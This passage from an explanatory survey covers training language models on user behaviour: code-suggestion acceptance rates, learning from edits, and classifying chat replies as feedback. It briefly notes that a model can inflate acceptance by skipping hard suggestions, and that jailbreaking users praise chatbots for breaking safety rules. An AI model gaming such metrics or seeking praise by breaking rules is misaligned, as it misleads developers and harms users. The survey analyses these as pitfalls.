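| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May and November releases resemble Cursor's result. Their acceptance rates were much higher, but developers accepted no more suggestions in total. This was partly deliberate, because developers had complained about too many suggestions. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the number of suggestions, since a model can raise its rate by making no suggestion in difficult cases. Choosing releases by acceptance rate somewhat favors models that do this, even if acceptance is never part of the reward. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the May model.

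GitHub has since moved closer to training on users' behaviour. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, which it claims led to "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", though it gives no figures. From 24 April 2026 it began doing the same with users on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions that users accepted or modified, their prompts, the surrounding code and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub doesn't explain whether an accepted suggestion becomes an example for SFT, a reward or something else. The higher acceptance rates could therefore come from training on more realistic code and prompts, and the record of what users accepted may have contributed little.

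## What can a model learn from users' edits?

Copying an answer suggests that the user had a use for the text, but doesn't show which parts of it were good. Editing a draft before using it provides more evidence, because it shows the text the user rejected, the text they preferred, and the exact words that differ.

Suppose an assistant drafts an email from a manager's notes and writes, "I wanted to let you know that the meeting is on Tuesday." The manager changes this to "The meeting is on Thursday" and sends it. A developer could train on this edit in three ways:

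| Reading of the edit | What the developer trains on |
|---|---|
| Example for SFT | The notes as the prompt, with "The meeting is on Thursday" as the target |
| Preference pair | The edited sentence as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one |
| Edit cost | The draft with a cost of 8, for reinforcement learning that favours drafts with low costs |

The cost in the last row is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The manager deleted seven words and replaced one. Dividing these eight edits by the draft's 12 words gives a cost of 0.67, which is easier to compare across drafts of different lengths.

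SFT assumes that the edited sentence is worth imitating, whereas the preference pair assumes only that it is better than the draft. The edit cost assumes that the number of changed words reflects how bad the draft was. That is doubtful even in this example, because fixing the wordy opening adds 7 to the cost, while fixing the wrong day, which could make someone miss the meeting, adds only 1.

### Training on each changed word

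An early method, from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), used the location of the changes directly. The data came from Abridge, a company whose software writes medical notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and medical scribes corrected the notes as part of their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The dataset covered 215 conversations from 10 physicians, and the researchers trained on 1,279 short summaries and their edits from 70 of those conversations.

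Their method, SALT, first aligns the draft with the edited version to find which words the user kept, deleted and added. Training then raises the probability of the kept and added words with the ordinary SFT loss, $-\log p$. For deleted words it uses the reverse, called an unlikelihood loss:

$$-\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the deleted word at that point in the draft. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.1 it is only 0.11. In the email, SALT would make "I wanted to let you know that" and "Tuesday" less likely, and "the meeting is on" and "Thursday" more likely. (One of the paper's printed formulas penalises added words, but its text makes clear that training should favour them.)

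The table shows how well a small model's summaries matched the reference texts. The measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words from 0 to 100. The "old examples" are human-written summaries from the model's original training data.

| Training | Match with edited notes | Match with original test notes |
|---|---|---|
| None on edits | Not reported | 36.07 |
| SFT on edited notes | 57.77 | 34.27 |
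| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| SFT, with old examples mixed in | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT, with old examples also treated as edits | 60.43 | 36.26 |

SALT did slightly better than SFT in both comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals for the match with edited notes overlap. Mixing in old examples helped more and also limited the decline on the original test notes. In the last row, Yao and colleagues treated each old human-written summary as if it were an edited version of the model's output. These imitation edits changed 46% of the tokens before filtering, compared with 6% in the clinicians' edits.

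That 6% is also the reason for the gap in the table's first row. The clinicians edited the original model's drafts and kept most of the words, so comparing those drafts with the edited notes would have unfairly favored the original model.

In a separate test with GPT-2, SALT scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1, SFT 38.1 and DPO 37.9 or 37.2, depending on its settings. The researchers suspect that DPO did badly because it penalises the whole draft, although the user changed only a little of it. More precisely, DPO penalises the draft from the first change onward, because the words before that are the same in both versions and cancel out in the loss. After the first change, DPO lowers the probability of the draft's kept words along with the deleted ones. In the email, the first word differs, so DPO would lower the probability of "the meeting is on" in the draft and raise it in the edited version.

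The edits were real, but the evidence that they improved the notes is limited. For privacy reasons, only GPT-4 judged the new summaries of the clinicians' own conversations. Two medical students ranked summaries for 25 examples from the older dataset and preferred those from the model in the table's last row.

### Turning edits into a written preference

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model's weights. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use a language model to describe what the user seems to want. From the email, it might infer "brief, no polite opening". The assistant then adds such a description to later prompts.

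The method, CIPHER, repeats a short cycle:

1. It turns the new task's text into a vector and finds the most similar past tasks, usually five.
2. A language model merges the preferences it inferred from those tasks into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is large, the language model infers a new preference from the two versions. If it is very small, CIPHER keeps the description it just used. It stores the result with the task's vector.

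Retrieval matters because a user's preferences depend on the situation. The manager may dislike polite openings in notes to colleagues but want them in letters to clients. Gao and colleagues prefer written descriptions partly because fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo safety properties that developers tested before release. Users can also read and correct a description.

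The experiments tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The user had a fixed preference for each kind of source document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages or a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The simulated user checked whether the draft satisfied the preference, and edited it only if it didn't. The assistant never saw the preference or the document's source. The table shows the total token changes over 200 tasks.

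| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all tasks, from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Past edits shown as examples (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the assistant | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single preference description for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, probably because the five kinds of document called for very different styles, so a description that suited one kind led to more edits on the others.

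The inferred descriptions were often inaccurate. The researchers measured how often a description was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preferences for other kinds. For emails, the best version's descriptions were closer only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This version may have reduced editing by learning traits that several email preferences shared, such as a conversational tone or directness.

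Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 outputs, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the true preference. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the test shows that people can follow a given preference much as GPT-4 did, not what they would have changed in their own emails.

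### Better, but not necessarily good

A busy manager may correct the day in a drafted email without adding the time and the room. The edited sentence is then better than the draft, but a poor model for future emails. The method in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that an edit improves the draft, not that it makes the draft ideal. The idea comes from *Coactive Learning*, in which Shivaswamy and Joachims applied it to systems such as search engines, where a user's clicks can imply a slightly better ranking than the one shown.

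If $R$ is the value of a text to the user, $y$ the draft, $\bar{y}$ the edited version and $y^*$ the best possible answer, the edit is informative to degree $\alpha$ when

$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \ge \alpha\,[R(y^*) - R(y)]$$

If the draft is worth 2 to the manager, the edited sentence 6 and the best email 10, the edit has gained 4 of the 8 points available, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The developer doesn't need to know any of these values. Tucker and colleagues also allow for edits that gain less than this or make the text worse. They prove a limit on how far the model's answers fall below the best ones on average. The limit is inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so if edits fix half as much and the other errors stay the same, the limit doubles.

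The CoRLL algorithm gets an improved version of each draft, pairs it with the original draft as a preference and updates the policy with DPO. The updated policy then writes new drafts. The researchers compared this with training on ordinary preference labels, where the policy writes both answers and a simulated annotator chooses one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original model.

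| Training data | Preferred over the original model: summaries | Preferred over the original model: helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Improved texts | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Improved texts, some actually worse | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choices between two of the model's own answers | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The lead over ordinary labels is large, at least for summaries, but the "improved texts" were complete answers from another language model, not edits. The researchers had already trained that model on human preferences for the task. It wrote up to five answers, and the simulation sorted them by quality and returned the first one that was better than the draft. The policy therefore learned from a stronger writer when it was trained on improved texts, but only from its own answers when it was trained on ordinary labels. This fits the theory, in which users contribute text the model wouldn't have found, but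 a manager who deletes seven words contributes much less.

In a version closer to editing, the stronger model rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. The policy still improved when the stronger model rewrote just five tokens, but Tucker and colleagues left this version out of their comparison with ordinary labels.

CoRLL also worked despite a high rate of mistaken preferences, over 35% for summaries and over 45% for helpful answers late in training. These mistakes were mild, however. They occurred when none of the stronger model's answers beat the draft and the simulation returned the best of them anyway. A real user who introduces a factual error could mislead the model much more.

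### When to use each reading

A developer can treat an edit as an example, a preference pair or a cost, or combine these approaches. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse when each works best. In their setup, the developer first trains on a log of prompts, drafts and edited versions. The assistant then serves users for a limited number of rounds, and each draft incurs an edit cost. The assistant can adapt during these rounds, but there are too few of them for another full fine-tuning run.

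The theory needs a model of how users edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who gets draft $y$ for prompt $x$ turns it into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy is ten times as likely to write the Thursday sentence as the Tuesday one, users must be ten times as likely to change Tuesday to Thursday as Thursday to Tuesday. This makes the preference pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model that DPO relies on. The researchers also assume that users turn any draft into the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$.

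How well SFT works depends on $\gamma$, the minimum share of the distance between the original policy and the ideal one that editing closes. SFT learns to produce the edited text, so if $\gamma$ is 0.9, at most 10% of the distance remains. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, up to 90% may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't reduce it.

DPO has no such limit, because each pair shows a direction for improvement even if the edited text is far from ideal. But it needs pairs that cover the kinds of answers the trained policy might write. The third option is to train a model to predict a draft's edit cost, then use reinforcement learning to lower that cost. This needs the least data when the edit cost follows a simple rule and the original policy already writes good answers fairly often. The model can also predict the edit cost of drafts that nobody has edited, whereas the reward model in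 IFLLM needed a recording of a reader.

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on the tasks from Gao and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Qwen3 32B as the user. A strong user edited the draft to satisfy every part of a preference. A weak user applied only some parts each time, for instance shortening a text without changing its tone. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user, and always tested with the strong user.

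They also tried two combinations. The early ensemble trains one policy on the DPO and SFT losses together. The late ensemble keeps several trained policies and chooses between them during use, favouring those whose drafts have needed little editing so far while still trying the others occasionally. The table shows the average number of word changes per word of the draft.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
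|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results for summaries fit the theory well. Training on the strong user's edits nearly halved the cost, but training on the weak user's edits barely changed it. For emails, the difference was small. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user's edits on both tasks, as predicted, though the gap for summaries was within the variation between runs.

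Training with DPO on the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training. Policies trained with DPO or the early ensemble tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repeated text before scoring the outputs. A theory about how much users improve drafts doesn't predict this failure. Adding the SFT loss reduced the cost for summaries from 1.08 to 0.21. Chang and colleagues similarly used an SFT term to stabilise DPO in the IFLLM experiments.

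The paper recommends the late ensemble because its worst result is closest to the best method's. But the gap was 0.159 for the late ensemble and 0.161 for the early ensemble, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On emails, DPO alone did better than the late ensemble, which used some of its 200 rounds on weaker policies. The main results were similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time.

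Misra and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement-learning method, because it was difficult to implement. They used edit distance only as a test score and to help choose between policies, so the experiments don't show whether a policy trained to reduce edit distance would write better drafts.

### Learning from the code that developers keep

The largest test with real users comes from Tencent Cloud. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model on the work of developers who used the company's CodeBuddy assistant. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users, who triggered an average of 273 completion requests each per day.

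Whenever the assistant receives a request, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code in the gap between them as the developer accepts or edits suggestions or types something else. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats whatever is now in the gap as the correct answer to the original request.

This text often contains much more than one suggestion should, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical step. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and examples where it is unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Dong and colleagues also reduced the share of very short completions and of unusual edits, such as large pasted blocks. They used 50,000 of the resulting examples for supervised fine-tuning of a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

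Over five months, while the researchers improved this process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The assistant's share of all code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, and it rose in every programming language reported.

These gains are substantial, and the external results make it less likely that the model only learned the habits of Tencent's own developers. But acceptance rates depend on the number and length of a model's suggestions, as GitHub found with Copilot, and the reported results include neither. Echo's training examples also include cases where the right answer was to suggest nothing, so part of the increase in acceptance could come from fewer unwanted suggestions.

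The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of edits. Echo's loss uses the final code but not the rejected suggestion. For the manager's email, it would train on "The meeting is on Thursday" whether the manager had edited a draft or written the sentence from scratch. The baseline had learned from static code, so some of the gain may come from recent examples of real work in the right format. Training a third model on code that the same developers wrote without suggestions would show how much their corrections add.

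### What the edited text can hide

Of the five main studies in this section, only two trained on edits by people doing their own work.

| Study | Who changed the drafts for training | How the researchers tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Doctors and medical scribes | Overlap with edited notes, GPT-4, and two medical students |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Edits by GPT-4, with small checks by people |
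| Tucker and colleagues | A stronger language model | That model's preferences, and GPT-4 |
| Misra and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Edits by Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Dong and colleagues | Developers at Tencent Cloud | Acceptance by developers inside and outside the company |

The simulated users in the studies by Gao and Misra know what they want and respond to every draft accordingly, but real users overlook things. Suppose the manager deletes the polite opening but doesn't notice that the day is wrong. The SFT target becomes "The meeting is on Tuesday", and SALT treats "Tuesday" as a word the manager approved. The edit cost falls from 0.67 to 0.58 because the manager missed the worst mistake, which makes the draft look better. The preference pair is affected least, since the shorter sentence is still an improvement, but it gives the model no reason to correct the day. If no user ever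 notices a certain kind of error, Misra and colleagues' theory also stops applying, because it requires some chance that users will produce the best answer.

People also change drafts that were right when the assistant wrote them. If somebody moves a meeting after the assistant has copied its date correctly from the notes, training on the edit teaches the model to contradict its notes. Other edits are a matter of taste. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a clinician corrected an error or followed a personal preference, and suggest using corrections to improve the general model and preferences to personalise it. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a later study of edits to clinical documentation, warns against their assumption that every clinician's edit can serve as a correct answer. The same problem arises with code, where Dong and colleagues note that the final version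 may be a quick workaround that its developer meant to replace.

An edit rarely gives the reason for a change, but a typed request for revision sometimes does. A developer could also compare edits across users. If many people delete the same polite opening, the opening is probably a fault in the general model, whereas a change that only one manager makes belongs in that manager's profile. Comparing edits wouldn't reveal errors that everyone overlooks.

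Abandoned drafts are harder to handle, because users may not edit the worst ones at all. The manager might close the email and phone everyone instead. Gao et al. and Misra et al. both give an unedited draft the best possible score, which is reasonable for a simulated user who always edits a bad draft. In a real log, the same rule would count the abandoned email as perfect. Echo avoids part of this problem by tracking what ends up in the gap that a code suggestion was meant to fill, so it can learn from a developer who ignores the suggestion and types something else there.

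Like uncopied answers, unedited drafts are therefore a mixture of good and bad. Edited drafts are also a selected group, since people tend to fix a draft when that is easier than starting again. An email assistant could partly separate the good unedited drafts from the bad by recording whether the user sent the text. It could then label only the drafts sent unchanged as needing no edits, and leave unsent drafts unlabeled.

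## How are users' replies turned into training labels, and how reliable are they?

When a chatbot's answer doesn't address what people asked, they are more likely to reply than to edit it, and the reply may explain what was wrong. Chat logs contain many such replies, mixed with new questions, requests for the next step in a task and small talk. To get training labels, a developer must first find the replies that comment on the previous answer, and researchers usually use a language model for this.

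### The WildChat and LMSYS logs

Most of the research uses two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains more than a million conversations, which users shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models, collected from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). Many Chatbot Arena users were therefore testing chatbots, and they set more odd or badly defined tasks than WildChat's users. WildChat's conversations are longer and closer to everyday work.

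A log can show a user's reaction to an answer only if the user wrote again. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) removed the LMSYS conversations that were too short to contain a reply, which left 334,319 of the one million.

### Sorting replies into categories

Don-Yehiya and colleagues divide feedback into four negative categories and one positive. One of the researchers read 300 LMSYS conversations, left out those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

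| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user asks for the same thing in other words | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Correction | "No, I wanted the 2019 figures" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Thanks or praise | "Great!" | 9 |

Even people don't always agree on what counts as feedback. A second annotator labelled 68 of the same conversations, and the two annotators' agreement on whether feedback was present had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

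The researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to label the rest. They gave it the category definitions and a whole conversation, and asked it to copy out any words that contained feedback and name the category. A script then discarded any copied text that didn't appear in the user's messages, because language models sometimes invent quotations.

The categories were essential. When the researchers asked instead for any text that revealed the user's satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the human annotations. It often picked the user's original request, which came before there was an answer to comment on.

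### How accurate the labels are

With the categories, Mixtral found 134 pieces of feedback in the hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 matched the annotations, a precision of 43%, and only 38 of those were in the right category. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It never confused praise with complaints, so the main difficulty was deciding whether a reply was feedback at all. In one conversation, a chatbot explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral treated this as a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question.

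Mixtral then processed all 334,319 conversations and produced 173,859 labels. If the precision was the same as in the test, nearly 100,000 of these wouldn't match a human annotation.

Liu and colleagues improved the prompt by adding worked examples and tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 108 conversations in which they had labelled every message after the first. The model correctly distinguished positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback 55% of the time, and its accuracy was 49% when negative feedback was split into its four categories. The two annotators agreed with each other much better, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.60 on the same tasks.

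GPT-4o-mini did even worse on the simplest question, whether a message contained any feedback, with 42% accuracy. By the paper's counts, 271 of 327 follow-up messages did contain feedback. If the test used the same messages, labelling all of them as feedback would have been 83% accurate.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with the larger GPT-4o and a list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4o's kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with one another. Most of the training data comes from dissatisfaction, so the less reliable label matters more. Earlier researchers had derived the list from conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the labels still depend indirectly on explicit feedback.

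Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even for the same logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's messages, but with its own categories.

| Log | Source of the labels | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | 35% of conversations |
| LMSYS | Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Mixtral | 45% of the first 1,000 conversations |
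| WildChat | Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Mixtral | 49% of the first 1,000 conversations |
| WildChat | Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | At most 13% of conversations |
| WildChat | Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 38% of follow-up messages |
| WildChat | Liu and colleagues, by hand | 92% of follow-up messages in 34 conversations |

The table covers only conversations with at least one follow-up message. Part of the variation comes from classifier mistakes, but much of it probably reflects different definitions of feedback. If a user reads a business plan and writes, "Can you add a section on costs?", the plan may have been incomplete, or the user may have moved on to the next step. A developer who counts almost any related message as feedback gets many more labels than one who uses a narrow definition, but many of those labels don't reflect real criticism.

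Long conversations also supply a disproportionate share of the labels. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were attempts to get a better answer to an earlier request, with some feedback included. One frustrated user can therefore complain ten times about the same problem, and those complaints shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Unfair complaints and silent users

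Users can have a real complaint about an answer that was reasonable given what they asked. For example, a user might ask for a chart of last year's sales and then object that it isn't broken down by region, which the chatbot had no way of knowing they wanted. Training on this complaint penalises the answer even though the request was incomplete.

Liu and colleagues looked for such cases by scoring prompts on seven aspects of quality, such as specificity. Prompts that led to complaints scored slightly lower than random ones in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. This suggests that bad prompts cause some of the complaints from people who are testing chatbots. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because average scores can be similar even if many individual prompts left out something important. Refusals explain little in either log, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as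 common before complaints as elsewhere.

Praise can also mislead. Among LMSYS prompts, the ones that led to praise had the lowest quality of all. Many came from users trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, who praised it for going along so that it would continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers that broke the rules. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow unusually good prompts, perhaps because users were pleased when the chatbot handled a difficult request well.

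Users who don't comment at all leave a larger gap in the data. Only 1.25% of the WildChat messages that Jin and colleagues classified were positive feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 negative labels for every positive one. Their sensible explanation is that correcting a chatbot helps users get what they want, while thanking it has little practical use.

Suppose 100 people receive the same detailed answer. Five reply that it is too long, and the other 95 leave satisfied without replying. The log then contains only the five complaints, so training on it would favour a shorter answer that most of these people might like less. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias in their dataset.

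Users also let mistakes pass without comment, so silence after an answer is not a reliable sign of approval. It is as ambiguous as not copying the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 in which annotators marked 48 errors but users gave negative feedback only 11 times.

### Training on praised answers

The simplest way to use the labels is to train a model to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three base models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 such answers. A human judge compared 100 answers from each trained model with answers from its original version and preferred the trained model's answer in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of cases, respectively.

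These are large gains, but the original models had not been trained to chat, and almost any collection of conversations would have helped them. The researchers checked this by training Mistral 7B, the 7-billion-parameter model, on the same number of random LMSYS answers. GPT-4 preferred that version to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. The difference was 4 points when measured with one reward model and 6 with another. Selecting praised answers therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

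They then added negative examples from the two categories in which users point out an error. These answers had no better version to be paired with, so the researchers used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 78% to 79%. In this experiment the model learned which answers users had disliked, but not why.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

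WildFeedback uses more of the complaint's content. Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and the chatbot replies with eight paragraphs on light, soil, pests and watering. The user answers, "Too long. I only need to know how often to water it." Shi and colleagues would process this conversation as follows.

| Step | Result for the basil conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o classifies the reply | Dissatisfaction, because the style doesn't suit the user and they want a revision |
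| GPT-4o summarises what the user wants | "The user prefers short answers and wants to know how often to water the plant." |
| The method cuts the conversation just before the disappointing answer | The prompt is the original question about basil |
| The disappointing answer becomes the rejected one | The eight paragraphs |
| GPT-4o answers the prompt again, with the summary and a reminder to be safe in its instructions | "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every few days." |
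| The policy trains with SFT on the new answer, then with DPO on the pair | The short answer becomes more probable and the long one less |

The policy is trained without the complaint or the summary. It learns to give the short answer to the original question, which could be useful if most people find answers like the first one too long. But this user's reply also narrowed the question. Someone else who asks how to keep basil alive may need to know about light, and the pair trains the policy to leave it out.

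The researchers applied the method to WildChat's 148,715 conversations with at least one follow-up message. GPT-4o labeled about 9% of them as showing dissatisfaction and about 4% as showing satisfaction, somewhat lower rates than *DRIFT* reports for the same dataset. The method produced 20,281 preference pairs.

In a second version, the policy itself wrote both answers, one with the summary in its instructions and one without. The user saw neither answer, so the complaint affects training only through GPT-4o's summary. In *DRIFT*, which learns mainly from dissatisfaction, every pair instead includes an answer that a real user rejected.

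A new answer doesn't always satisfy the preference it was meant to. To check this, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summary as a checklist and had it compare the two answers in 500 pairs. The new answer won over 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. The researchers dropped the smaller models' pairs in which the new answer hadn't won, but kept all of GPT-4o's. The check is rather unreliable, since GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 57% of comparisons and the judges agreed with one another on 63%.

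The researchers trained three small chat models, Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Phi 3 made one of the clearest gains, with its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 24.3% to 34.9%. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. When the researchers instead trained Phi 3 on GPT-4o's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o choosing the better of two answers, it reached 32.5%, so most of the gain did not require user feedback.

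Training on WildFeedback gave higher scores than training on UltraFeedback in 19 of 24 comparisons across models and benchmarks, often by a small margin. But the two datasets also contain different prompts, so the improvement could come from WildChat's real prompts rather than from users' complaints about the answers. Training on the same WildChat prompts with new answers written without the summary would have separated the two explanations.

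### A model that labels its own past moves

WildFeedback uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, to interpret users' complaints and, in its main version, to write the better answers, so it is hard to tell what the policy learned from users and what it learned from GPT-4o. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using a single small model for everything.

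They tested the idea in a game where a person sees ten abstract shapes and must get the model to select three to five of them, usually by describing them over several messages. The first clue might be "the one like a bat". If the model picks the wrong shape, the person will probably write "no, undo that" or try a different description. The game ends when the model has selected exactly the right shapes, or after 20 turns.

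The researchers briefly trained IDEFICS2-8B, a model that handles text and images, on 25 games between people, then deployed it to play about 330 games per round with paid participants. After each round, they gave the original IDEFICS2-8B the text of the games and asked it to classify the person's reply to each move as positive or negative. They then trained the deployed model on the moves labeled positive in all the rounds so far and deployed it again. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

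The method works because understanding a complaint can be much easier than doing the task. Someone who doesn't know a language well enough to follow directions may still recognise "no, not that one". Chen and colleagues make this argument about language models, and their results support it, because the model initially failed most games but could still label moves well enough to learn from them.

This is the strongest demonstration that labels from replies can improve a model, because people played against every version and the game determined who had succeeded. But the game makes the labels unusually good, because the player has one clear goal and nearly every move gets a reaction. Only the last moves lack a label, because no reply follows them. Most answers in ordinary chat also get no reply, so they would have no label either.

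### Does it help to know what the complaint said?

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that WildFeedback lacks. They took messages whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each. For one, the model was given only the user's original message. For the other, it was also given the original answer and the complaint. The model and the messages were the same in both cases, so any difference between the new answers is due to the added conversation.

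They then used SFT to train two base models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the results on MTBench, which has 80 short questions in two parts, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and more complex. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Log | Base model | MTBench, without complaint | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
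|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna 7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral 7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MTBench score in three of the four settings and made no difference in the other. It lowered the WildBench score in every setting, by 20 points in one. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training and slightly lower after learning from the complaints.

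Whether users had complained also made little difference. Models trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random messages from the same logs did at least as well on WildBench as those trained on messages that had led to complaints. On MTBench, training on the messages with complaints gave better results for Vicuna and worse results for Mistral. (The paper's text reports three of four settings in favour of the messages with complaints, but its table shows two.) The researchers had hoped that complaints would make training more efficient by pointing to the model's weaknesses, but there is little sign of this.

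KTO, which used only whether the reply was positive or negative, was usually the weakest method. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions are already clear and detailed, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. Their comparison of the new answers with the original LMSYS answers supports this. A reward model scored GPT-4o-mini's answer higher than the original 89% of the time when both models were given the user's complaint, but only 61% of the time when the reward model was given just the original message. Many of the new answers were apparently good responses to the complaint but less suitable for the message that the policy was given in training.

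Mislabelled replies would make this worse. Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan for Rome, likes it, and then writes, "Now do one for Paris." If the classifier labels this a complaint, GPT-4o-mini may write a plan for Paris, and SFT will then train the policy to answer requests about Rome with plans for Paris. The classifier's precision was only 61%, so such cases may be common.

### Why later studies found larger gains

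Jin and colleagues used complaints in a similar way and got better results. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers in response to the user's reply, then paired each revision, which they call a user-guided rewrite, with the original answer as a preference pair for DPO. The training prompts also included a persona, a short summary of what each user seemed to like, based on that user's conversations. For comparison, they repeated the procedure without showing Llama the reply or its first answer.

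A second method, user-based rewards, also covers requests that got no reply. Llama generates 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model scores them using the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair. A control version omits the persona. The first column of results shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one in later conversations with 100 WildChat users.

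| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Later WildChat conversations (%) | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the reply | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
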